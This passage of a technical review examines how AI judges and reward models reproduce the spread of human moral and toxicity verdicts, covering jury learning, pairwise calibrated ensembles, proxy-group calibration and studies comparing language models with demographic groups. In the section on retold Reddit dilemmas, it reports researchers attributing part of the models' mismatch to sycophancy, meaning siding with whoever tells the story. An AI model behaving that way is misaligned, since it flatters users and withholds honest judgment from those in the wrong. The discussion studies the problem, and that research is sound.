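*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the second type for moderating online comments. The system predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. Whoever deploys it chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men or four conservatives and eight liberals, and the system outputs that jury's predicted verdict.

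Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five raters from a pool of 17,280 scored each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4. The raters also reported their gender, race, age, education, politics, whether they were parents and whether religion mattered to them. When the researchers reduced the scores to "toxic" or "not toxic", two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

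The model borrows from recommender systems, which predict how a particular viewer will like a particular film. It works as follows:

1. A language model pretrained on tweets, BERTweet, turns the comment into a vector of numbers.
2. The system adds a learned vector for the individual rater and others for the groups the rater belongs to. The group vectors pool data from all members, which helps when one person has rated only 20 comments. The individual vector captures how that person departs from their groups.
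3. A network combines the vectors and predicts the rater's score. Some of its layers multiply features together explicitly, so that the effect of a trait can depend on the comment.
4. To reach a verdict, the system fills the specified seats with randomly chosen raters who fit them, and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result.

Repeating the draw also shows how much the outcome depends on which jurors are drawn. For example, 85% of juries with the same make-up might call a comment toxic. The system can also search for the smallest change in the make-up that would reverse the verdict.

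On 5,000 comments not used in training, the model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which gives one number per comment, was off by 0.90. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and information about the individual accounts for the rest. This is a reason to be cautious about any approach that treats a demographic group as having one opinion, and it is why Gordon and colleagues model people instead of groups.

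The gains were largest for the groups where the standard classifier was worst. The average error for Black raters was 1.12 with the standard classifier and 0.65 with the jury model. For Asian raters, it was 0.83 and 0.62. Gordon and colleagues also tested predictions for whole juries on 550 comments that had ten raters each. The jury model's predictions were off from the average of the ten scores by 0.27, and the standard classifier's by 0.41.

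To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Switching from the standard classifier to a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of decisions on average. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time on the others.

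None of these figures measures calibration. When verdicts are yes or no, a miscalibrated judge can have a lower average absolute error than a calibrated one. If 70% of raters condemn an act, a judge that states 0.70 has an average absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one that states 1 has an error of only 0.30. Gordon and colleagues trained their model on squared error, which is lowest when the model states the true average, so it may be better calibrated than if they had trained it on absolute error, but they didn't test its calibration.

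Later work casts some doubt on how reliable jury learning is. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) used five datasets to compare it with several other methods, including their own model, which sends each input through two or three specialized subnetworks chosen according to the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which Gordon and colleagues had also used. One possible reason is that only 40% of raters overlapped between that dataset's training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% for the other datasets. A model that relies on a rater's past scores has little information about raters who weren't in its training data. The new model had the lowest error in every demographic group on toxicity,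 but was worse than a fine-tuned language model on a dataset of safety ratings where demographics had little influence.

Two studies have applied models of individual raters to moral verdicts. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) took the Reddit posts that Lourie and colleagues had collected and added the comments, which link each verdict to an identifiable user. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 users on 21,000 posts, about 16 verdicts per user, and predicts a user's verdict from what they have disclosed about themselves. A jury could draw on such predictions, but filling a seat reserved for a woman over 60 requires knowing a user's age and gender, which Reddit users disclose only if they choose to.

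Jury learning gives no per-group guarantee. Gordon and colleagues defend it as a fair procedure but make no promise about outcomes. They acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. Whoever fills the seats decides how much weight each group gets. In the 80/20 example, a jury with six seats for each group would average 0.55, and one with ten majority seats and two minority seats would average about 0.72. Allocating seats is the same choice as picking a rule from the table above. The advantage of a jury is that it makes this choice visible, and Gordon and colleagues want organizations to publish their juries so that others can object.

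The system could also support a guarantee of calibration within groups, though it doesn't yet have one. Before the jury averages its members' predictions, the system has a prediction for each pair of a case and a rater, which is the form the 2018 algorithm needs. An auditor could compare the predictions for older women with older women's verdicts and correct the predictions. The same is true of a language model prompted with a demographic profile, which gives one number per profile. After averaging, the output is a single number again, and the errors of the two groups again add up to at least 0.50.

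### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Jury learning requires a record of who gave each verdict, but the method Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* doesn't. It applies to reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers to guide its training. Developers usually train one reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and that model tends to favor the majority's preferences. Halpern and colleagues instead train a small ensemble of reward models and give each a weight, aiming for the ensemble's weighted preferences to divide in the same proportions as people's.

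Let *p*\* be the share of people who prefer one answer to another, and let *p̂* be the total weight of the reward models that score that answer higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\bigr] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers. The equivalent for moral verdicts would be a panel of artificial raters, each of which either condemns an act or doesn't, with the share that condemns matching the verdict rate. In spite of its name, this condition is closer to DistCE than to calibration, because it compares the two shares item by item.

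By the main theorem, 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up, are always enough to keep the average squared gap between the ensemble's split and the population's within ε. The proof is to draw *k* people at random and use each person's preferences as a reward model with weight 1/*k*. If a share *p*\* of the population prefers the first of two answers, the number in the sample who prefer it is a binomial count, so the expected squared gap is *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). At least one draw must do as well as the average over all draws. With ε = 0.01, a typical gap of 0.10, 25 reward models are enough for a population of any size.

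The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but not how to find one, since nobody can observe a person's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every split. In practice they build the ensemble greedily. They train one reward model on the observed vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, readjust the weights, and repeat.

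They tested this on four datasets with up to eight reward models, all based on Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward model that always picks one side could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models. In three of the datasets, people cast an average of 3.5 to 7.6 votes per comparison. In the fourth, other models supplied the preferences.

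That benchmark is easy for a moral judge to beat. A reward model that always picks a side in effect predicts a vote share of 0 or 1, so on a 70/30 split its squared error is at least 0.09. A judge that predicted 0.70 would have no error. The experiments therefore don't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one well-calibrated number. An ensemble also provides separate viewpoints, each consistent from one case to the next. A chatbot's developer can use these to show a user several answers or to pick the one that suits a stated preference.

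The viewpoints in the ensemble need not belong to any real group. Suppose half of the raters condemn lying to a friend and half condemn reading a partner's messages. The same half may condemn both acts, or each half may condemn only one. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish the two populations using the shares alone. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any ensemble that fits the shares. An ensemble can therefore be perfectly pairwise calibrated even if no member or combination of members matches the verdicts of women or of religious conservatives. The method does not guarantee calibration within each group, and checking for it requires group labels.

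Each rater counts once, so a group that makes up 20% of the rater pool has about 20% of the influence on each split, whatever its share of the public. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove extreme reward models from an ensemble with a limited loss of calibration. They measure extremeness by how often a reward model disagrees with the population. This is a sensible way to catch broken or malicious models, but it can't distinguish them from models that reflect a small, consistently dissenting group, because those disagree with the population just as often.

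### Proxy groups

Datasets often record verdicts but not the traits of the people who gave them. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, ask how much an auditor can still conclude if a second model predicts each person's group. They study predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000, so their groups are made up of those people rather than raters, but the same mathematics applies to raters.

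Let *g* be the true group and *ĝ* the guessed one, or proxy. The auditor needs to know how often the guess is wrong, err(*ĝ*), and the predictor's mean squared error, MSE(*f*). Then

$$\text{ECE}(f, g) \le \text{ECE}(f, \hat{g}) + \min\Bigl(\text{err}(\hat{g}),\ \sqrt{\text{MSE}(f)\cdot \text{err}(\hat{g})}\Bigr).$$

The calibration error on the true group can exceed the error on the guessed group only because of people the proxy misclassifies. Each of them can add at most 1, since probabilities and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, which gives the first term in the minimum. The second term is smaller when the predictor is very accurate, because then even misclassified people add little. This will rarely help with moral judges, because when raters disagree, even a good judge has a high squared error (at least 0.17 in the 80/20 example). The first term is smaller whenever the proxy's error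 rate is below the judge's squared error.

Bharti and colleagues take the largest of these bounds across the groups as the predictor's certified worst-case error. They then run a multicalibration algorithm on the proxy groups to lower it. For a decision tree that predicts income from Californian census data without data on race, the certified error fell from 0.21 to 0.13. For one that predicts public health insurance without data on sex, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The proxies for sex were fairly accurate because the data included whether a person had given birth in the past year. For a chest X-ray model, with proxies that predicted sex and race from the image, it fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Two other X-ray models started at 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting them made almost no difference.

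Unlike jury learning and pairwise calibration, this method gives a guarantee for each listed group. The guarantee is weak for small groups because the ECE in the bound is again weighted by group size. Suppose a proxy misclassifies 5% of raters and the measured error on the guessed group is 0.02, so the bound is 0.07. If the group makes up 20% of raters, the judge's average calibration error within it is at most 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35. If the group makes up 5%, the limit is 1.4, which is uninformative because calibration error cannot exceed 1.

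The developer who lists the groups decides which ones count. The certified figure depends on the worst group's result, so a large group's good result can't hide a small group's bad one, but group size still affects the figure through the weighting. Bharti and colleagues warn that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and recommend using them only to assess and promote fairness.

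Proxies supply missing group labels, but a judge that reads only the case still gives one number for groups that disagree about it. Correcting it on guessed groups therefore runs into the same conflict as correcting it on true ones. To avoid this conflict, the judge would need to see whatever the proxy sees, such as a Reddit user's other comments. Someone would also have to measure how often the guesses are wrong, which requires at least one sample of raters whose traits are known.

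## Language models against human moral verdicts on rules of thumb and Reddit dilemmas

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of everyday norms containing 292,000 rules of thumb written by crowd workers, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Most rules have one rater, but 400 have 50 raters each, from a pool of 100 US residents who also gave their gender, age, income and other details. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used these 400 rules in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* to test which groups' answers 11 language models matched most closely.

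### Distance from a group's most common answer

The raters estimated what portion of people probably agree with each rule. They chose from five answers: under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90% and over 90%. In August 2024, Galarnyk and colleagues put the same question to the models and scored the results with their Absolute Distance Alignment Metric, or ADA-Met. The five answers get the numbers 0 to 4, and the score is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the group's most common one:

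$$\text{ADA-Met}(G) = \frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{400}\bigl|\,\text{mode}_G(i) - s(i)\,\bigr|$$

Here *s(i)* is the model's answer on rule *i* and mode*_G(i)* is the most common answer in group *G*. If several answers tie, the formula uses their average. A refusal counts as 4 steps, the largest possible distance.

Measured against all raters combined, average errors ranged from 0.42 to 2.56 steps, and the wording of the prompt made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was about 0.8 steps off with the plain question and about 2.5 steps off when each option came with a one-line description.

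Nine of the 11 models came closest to raters aged 18 to 29, and the other two to raters in their thirties. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000. The other three, including GPT-4o, came closest to people earning under $30,000. The paper's summary omits this exception and states that models favour "younger, higher-income groups". Gender made no clear difference, with six models closest to women and five to men. All 11 came closest to people who had never married and to people without children.

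### How far the ranking can be trusted

Models score worse on ADA-Met for small groups even if those groups think exactly like everyone else. Suppose that in every group half of the members would answer 75–90%, three in ten would answer over 90% and two in ten would answer about 50%. A model that answers 75–90% is at distance zero from any very large group. With five raters, another answer is often the most common or ties for it by chance, and the model's average distance is 0.33. With 19 raters it is about 0.2.

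Only 11 raters were aged 50 to 69, so five or six of them rated each rule, compared with about 19 raters in their thirties. That alone could make the oldest group come out furthest from the models. Larger numbers may also have brought the never-married (56 raters, against 35 married and nine divorced or separated) and the childless (64, against 36 parents) closer to the models. Group size doesn't explain why most models were closer to the 26 raters in their twenties than to the 38 in their thirties, or why the closest income bracket had only 15 raters. But Galarnyk and colleagues list the closest group for each model without testing whether the gap between it and the second-closest group was larger than chance would produce.

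The most common answer also hides disagreement among raters. If 26 raters say that over 90% of people agree with a rule and 24 say under 1%, the group's answer is "over 90%", and a model that answers "about 50%" is two steps off.

A more basic problem is that the raters reported what they thought others believe, not their own verdicts. Someone who thinks a rule is wrong may know that most people accept it. A model that comes closest to people in their twenties therefore comes closest to their impression of what others think, which may differ from their own moral views. Galarnyk and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions, so the answers probably partly reflect the raters' own verdicts, but nobody has measured how much.

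An older analysis of the same 400 rules makes a large age effect less likely. Forbes and colleagues regressed the raters' answers on their demographic traits, controlling for the rule, and found no significant association between age and estimated agreement. Women, people in cities and people in larger households gave somewhat higher estimates, and people with higher incomes gave very slightly lower ones. All the coefficients were small, at most 0.07 for a difference of one standard deviation in the trait. An age difference is still possible, because two age groups can give the same average estimate while disagreeing about which rules are popular.

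### A calibration check on the same rules

To check calibration, the raters would have to say whether they themselves agree with each rule, and the model would have to give a probability that a person agrees. Within each group, the evaluator would then compare the model's probabilities with the share of verdicts that agree, one probability band at a time. If a model gives about 0.80 for 100 of the rules, and raters over fifty agree in 64% of their verdicts on those rules, its probabilities in that band are about 0.16 too high for that group.

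The existing answers only allow a substitute test, which is to compare the model's stated range with the group's average estimate. This would show whether the two agree about public opinion, but both could be wrong.

Even with the right question, a group that makes up 10% of the pool would contribute five of the 50 raters on each rule. If the group's true verdict rate is 0.70, the share observed among five raters misses it by 0.17 on average, so a judge that stated 0.70 would appear to be off by that much. That much noise makes a rule-by-rule comparison (DistCE) useless for such a group. Pooling 100 rules gives 500 verdicts and a margin of error of about 0.04 if all the verdicts are independent. But they come from the same ten people, and if a few of them approve of nearly everything, adding rules won't average that out. Even with pooling, calibration can't be measured for most racial groups,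 since 83 of the 100 raters identified only as white, two as Black and two as Asian.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Reddit has actual verdicts in much larger numbers. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole from the second half of 2024, with the direct replies to each. GPT-4o mini rewrote the posts as neutral retellings so that the models under test couldn't recall the original threads. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini three times whether each retelling still looked like a post from that forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, or 32 per dilemma.

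Each model judged each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and the gap is the difference between the share of "acceptable" replies and the share of commenters who cleared the poster. The table gives the average gap at temperature 1, which lets replies vary. Every gap was larger at temperature 0, which removes most of the variation.

| Model or method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| o1 | 0.23 |
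| o3-mini | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |
| Council of all the models | 0.22 |
| Personas with a sampled age and gender | 0.29 |
| Personas inferred from Reddit activity | 0.27 |

Seven of the ten models had larger average gaps than a judge that stated 0.50 for every dilemma would have, and the best single model improved on that baseline by only 0.02. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of consensus, from 50–60% agreement among commenters up to 90–100%, so the majority averages about 75%. Always stating 0.50 would therefore give an average gap of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Always giving the majority's verdict with complete certainty would also give an average gap of 0.25, the average size of the minority.

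The models were closer to human verdicts than a coin flip would be when people agreed, but further away when people were divided. On the nearly unanimous dilemmas, the models' gaps were small, while a coin flip would be off by 0.45. On the most divided ones, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the council, while a coin flip would be off by only 0.05. A gap of 0.34 there means that a model gave the same verdict in roughly 85% of its replies although people were split almost evenly. According to the 2025 preprint, that verdict was usually "acceptable".

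Within a probability band, a judge's overestimates on some dilemmas can cancel out its underestimates on others. Little cancels when the judge gives a probability close to 1, because the share of people who reach that verdict can't be much higher. For a judge that gives only 0 or 1, the ECE exactly equals the average gap on single dilemmas. The models' one-sided answers on divided dilemmas therefore point to real miscalibration, although Russo and colleagues didn't sort the results into bands to measure it.

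### How much of the gap is sampling noise

With 32 verdicts per dilemma, even a perfect imitator would show a gap. Suppose a model's replies came from exactly the same distribution as people's verdicts, with a share *p* on one side. Two independent sets of 32 would still differ, on average, by about

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{32}}.$$

That is 0.10 when people split evenly, 0.09 when 75% agree and 0.04 when 95% agree. The average over the five consensus levels is about 0.08.

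Subtracting 0.08 from every gap in the table would overcorrect for noise, because chance inflates the average gap only when the true gap is small enough for sampling error to reverse its direction. Suppose a model says "acceptable" all 32 times and the true share of people who agree is 0.60. A sample of commenters might give 0.50 or 0.70, making the gap 0.50 or 0.30, but the average gap would still be 0.40. If the true gap and the noise are treated as independent errors, a typical measured gap of 0.25 implies a true gap of √(0.25² − 0.08²) ≈ 0.24, so noise accounts for only about 0.01 of it. Noise matters much more for methods reported to have closed the gap.

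### Personas and value profiles

Russo and colleagues tested whether the gaps arose because the models were answering as the wrong sort of person. They gave the model a different persona for each reply, in two versions, but neither did better than OpenAI's models with no persona. In the first version, they drew an age and gender from those that commenters had disclosed. In the second, they estimated each commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the forums where that person posted, and gave the model those scores.

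The mixture of personas didn't reproduce the pooled vote, but this is little evidence about groups, because nobody compared the "older woman" persona's answers with older women's verdicts. The data would allow such a comparison. A group with 10% of the commenters would have only about three verdicts per dilemma but more than 5,000 in total, which is plenty for pooling into bands. The inferred traits are guesses, so someone would also have to measure their error rate, as with any proxy group.

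Russo and colleagues had more success with values. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the values that commenters appeal to in their explanations, such as loyalty or privacy. The researchers reduced 3,783 different expressions to 60 values.
2. The method counts how often each value occurs overall, and builds a distribution of values for each topic that stays close to the overall one. A parameter α controls how close.
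3. For each dilemma, it draws as many value profiles from the topic's distribution as there are human verdicts. A profile might consist of three values with weights.
4. The model judges the dilemma once for each profile, with instructions to follow it, and the share of "acceptable" replies becomes the prediction.

The average gap fell from 0.22 for the council to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and fairness, did not improve results.

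The average gap of 0.08 is somewhat suspicious because it is about what a perfect imitator would score with 32 replies per dilemma. The 0.05 figure is even harder to accept. On an evenly split dilemma, chance variation in 32 independent replies produces an average gap of about 0.07, even if the model's underlying tendency matches the observed vote exactly. Averaging the replies over several runs could explain the lower figure, and the paper describes ten runs per setting in its analysis of α. That analysis also gives reason for caution because the gap depends heavily on α. It was 0.08 at α = 10, the best of five settings, but 0.14 at α = 5 and 0.12 at α = 20.

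A test on 300 new dilemmas is more convincing. The gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11, a large improvement, though the remaining gap is still larger than noise alone would explain. The coin-toss judge would match the method on the most divided dilemmas by stating 0.50, but it couldn't come near 0.11 on a mixture of divided and nearly unanimous ones, so the method must also be distinguishing between the two kinds.

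Value profiles succeeded where personas failed, which suggests that values may be a better basis for grouping raters than age or gender. The comparison is confounded, however, because the value profiles include information from the explanations people gave on each topic, while the personas include none. The method also builds its profiles from all commenters together. Predicting women's verdicts would require building the profiles from women's explanations and testing them against women's verdicts, and Russo and colleagues did neither.

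### Retold dilemmas

On the original posts, the models matched the commenters much more closely when more than 90% sided with the poster than when more than 90% condemned the poster. The KL divergence between the models' and commenters' verdict distributions, which is zero when the two are identical, was 0.12 when commenters sided with the poster and above 0.35 when they condemned the poster. Russo and colleagues attribute this gap to sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. On the rewritten posts, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. People who ask a chatbot about their own quarrels tell the story much as the original posters did, so results on the rewritten posts probably overstate how well the models do when the user is in the wrong.

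The models also judged neutral retellings of the posts, while the commenters had read the originals. In a check with 100 participants, people who read the retellings picked the usual answer to factual questions, such as who the narrator was, 86% to 92% of the time. The check didn't cover moral verdicts, so it's unclear whether the commenters would have voted the same way on the retellings.

The preprint reports that 63% of comments cleared the poster and 27% condemned them, but the published version reports the reverse, so it is unclear which verdict was more common. Anyone checking calibration would have to settle this first to know whether a model that leans towards "acceptable" leans the same way as the commenters.

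### An earlier attempt at fine-tuning

The coin-toss judge is also a useful yardstick for an older study of the *Scruples* data. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, trained three small models on human verdicts from two sets, the Reddit anecdotes and a set of "dilemmas" in which people choose the less ethical of two actions. They compared the models' next-token probabilities with the verdicts before and after training, using cross-entropy loss:

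$$-\bigl[\,v\log f + (1-v)\log(1-f)\,\bigr]$$

where *v* is the human share and *f* the model's probability. A judge that always states 0.50 has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, however people voted.

| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

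On the dilemmas, all three models started out worse than a coin, and two were still slightly worse after training. The gains on the anecdotes were larger, but Senthilkumar and colleagues reduced those votes to a majority label, so the gains don't show that the models came closer to the vote shares. (Some figures in the paper's text disagree with its tables. The ones here come from the tables.)

The untrained probabilities could be extreme. When asked which is less ethical, posting amateur work on a piano forum or being angry with a boyfriend over a lack of trust, 80% of people chose the anger. Mistral gave that answer a probability of 5%, Zephyr 2% and GPT-4 99.8%. The paper counts this as a success for GPT-4, which picked the popular answer, but its probability was almost 20 points too high.

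### Whose verdicts Reddit supplies

The noise estimate above assumed that commenters judge independently. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiment, 2,159 participants each read two Reddit dilemmas, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and then answered again after seeing some information about how Reddit users had voted. A control group answered twice without seeing any. In the control group, 5.3% of responses weakened, meaning that the participant changed verdict or became less confident. When participants saw how the vote had split, 15.9% weakened. The rate was 27.3% for those who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

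Reddit commenters can usually read earlier comments before posting their own. If they react as the participants did, a thread will look more one-sided than its commenters' private opinions. A judge calibrated to the thread will then overstate how much people agree, even if more comments are collected.

The experiment allows a rough check for social pressure on Reddit commenters. An overall weakening rate of 15.9% implies that about 41% of first verdicts in that condition agreed with the Reddit minority. The minority held between 30% and 50% of the vote in 105 of the dilemmas and less than 30% in the other 30. If the minority's share was spread evenly within those ranges, only about 34% of commenters were in the minority. So people who judged alone seem to have disagreed with the majority somewhat more often than commenters did. Social pressure would produce this gap, but a difference between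 the two populations could too.

Reddit commenters are not a representative sample of the public. Russo and colleagues describe them as people who are comfortable discussing personal matters online, and expect their verdicts to reflect Western, English-speaking norms. Commenters also choose which threads to join, so the people who judge a post about a wedding may differ from those who judge one about a debt. An AI judge calibrated on Reddit verdicts is therefore calibrated to the people who chose to comment on each post.

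The first verdicts in the experiment avoid several of these problems. Participants gave them before seeing any votes, on dilemmas assigned at random, and Chen and colleagues recorded their age, sex and country. There are 4,318 of these verdicts on 135 dilemmas, again about 32 per dilemma, and half come from women. That is enough for a first calibration check on women and men separately, but a small minority would have few verdicts per dilemma. Chen and colleagues were studying people and didn't test an AI judge against these verdicts.

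### Newer models

No published work appears to have repeated the rules-of-thumb study or the Reddit study on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest work covers somewhat older models and mostly measures something else. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same label as the majority of human raters 88% to 89% of the time. But a judge can agree with the majority every time and still have a gap of 0.25 on the Moral Dilemma Dataset. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models separately whether reporting a wrongdoer is right, whether people would do it, and what the model itself would decide. However, the answers are yes or no, and the second question is about what people do, which can differ from what they approve of.

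*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports the average probabilities that language models gave to verdicts on posts from r/AmITheAsshole. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave 87% to the verdict that clears the poster, Qwen3 4B gave 47%, and Llama 3.2 3B gave 23%. A calibrated model's average must equal the share of posts that received that verdict, so at most one of these models can be calibrated on those posts. Adding unrelated negative material lowered Qwen's average probability that the poster was in the wrong from 49% to 12%, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

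Language models tend towards extreme answers outside Reddit dilemmas too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study of self-driving car dilemmas, in which larger models shared people's overall preferences but expressed them almost deterministically, while people's answers were graded.

A good average can also hide failures on particular kinds of cases. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) had 40 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, rate the severity of social media comments about 50 categories of people. In that paper, "calibration" means how strongly a model reacts, not whether its probabilities match verdict rates. Thirteen models looked well aligned with human raters in the median category, but 12 of them reacted to the wrong moral features in at least one category, most often in politics. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because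 a model had 50 categories in which it could fail.

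## Twenty-three language-model judges compared with demographic groups

Russo and colleagues gave language models demographic personas but did not compare a persona's answers with those of the group it described. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) made that comparison for 23 models, but the models rated the tone of short texts instead of giving moral verdicts.

All 23 judges are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven are base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. Eleven of these twelve are counterparts of the base models.

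The human data consist of 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who judged on a five-point scale how intimate a tweet is, how offensive a Reddit comment is or how polite a work email is. The ratings come from a larger collection that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Beyond Demographics*. That collection records each rater's gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues dropped groups with too few raters, so the results don't cover non-binary or Hispanic raters, people who didn't finish high school, or people over 70.

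### From answer tokens to a similarity score

Occhipinti and colleagues give a language model a prompt containing a text and five options lettered A to E, which ends where the model should print a letter. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They take the probabilities of the five letters and divide each by their sum to get a label distribution, which they compare with a group's ratings. To make the model judge as a member of that group, they put a profile at the top of the prompt, stating for example that the reader is White and aged 35 to 39.

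The five letters held at least 96.7% of the probability in every model, leaving at most 3.3% for refusals or other responses. But a model's letter probabilities may not match the answer it would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that they heavily misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and Occhipinti and colleagues didn't check them against written answers. Letter probabilities also aren't explicit estimates of how people would answer, which a moral judge should give.

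To compare two distributions, Occhipinti and colleagues use the Earth Mover's Distance, or EMD. If each distribution is a row of five piles of earth, the EMD is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how many steps it moves. For a model's distribution *p* and a group's distribution *q* on a scale with *K* options,

$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Bigl|\sum_{j\le k}p_j - \sum_{j\le k}q_j\Bigr|, \qquad s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}.$$

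The score *s* is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions at opposite ends of the scale. It comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which used it to compare models with opinion polls. Total variation distance, which DistCE uses, would count a one-step miss and a four-step miss as equally bad.

The paper's main example is a Reddit comment that mocks old men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it is, from A (not at all) to E (very). The last three rows give the probabilities from Llama 70B.

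| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Model, man's profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Model, woman's profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If A counts as 0, B as 0.25 and so on up to 1, both groups have a mean rating of 0.375, but the men cluster in the middle, while half of the women saw nothing offensive and one found the comment very offensive. The running totals are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for women. They differ by 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to an EMD of one step, so *s* is 0.75. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), an earlier study of the same comments, compared models with each group's average and would have missed this difference.

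By the same method, the model's answer with the man's profile is 0.35 steps from the men's ratings (*s* = 0.91), and its answer with the woman's profile is 1.30 steps from the women's (*s* = 0.67). Without a profile, the scores would be 0.76 for men and 0.64 for women. Both profiles helped, but the woman's helped only a little because, with it, the model gave a probability close to 1 that a woman would find the comment harmless.

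The example is useful for explaining the score but is poor evidence about men and women. Two groups of four drawn at random from a population that rates like these eight people combined would differ by about 0.8 steps on average, not much less than the one-step difference here.

### Whom the judges match without a profile

Without a profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap in *s* between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, or about 0.36 and 0.19 steps. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to raters with a college degree. Scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were mostly closest to the oldest raters and instruction-tuned models to the youngest.

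The number of raters in each group inflates these gaps. Each text has only about six ratings, most of them from White raters. In a sample of the offensiveness data that Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) drew for *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, White raters supplied 75% of the ratings and Black raters 12%. A comment with eight ratings therefore has about six from White raters and one from a Black rater.

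If a group's opinion is split evenly between two neighbouring options, a perfect judge gives each a probability of 0.5. This judge scores 1 when compared with many raters, but only 0.875 when compared with a single rater, who can choose only one option and so is always half a step away from the judge's prediction. The loss of 0.125 is larger than the White–Black gap for base models.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this by keeping one random rating per group on each text and repeating the comparison 20 times. The gaps for base models shrank a lot and a few reversed, so most of the 0.089 reflects the number of raters. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but these models all still matched White raters best, so the direction of their gap is more reliable than its size.

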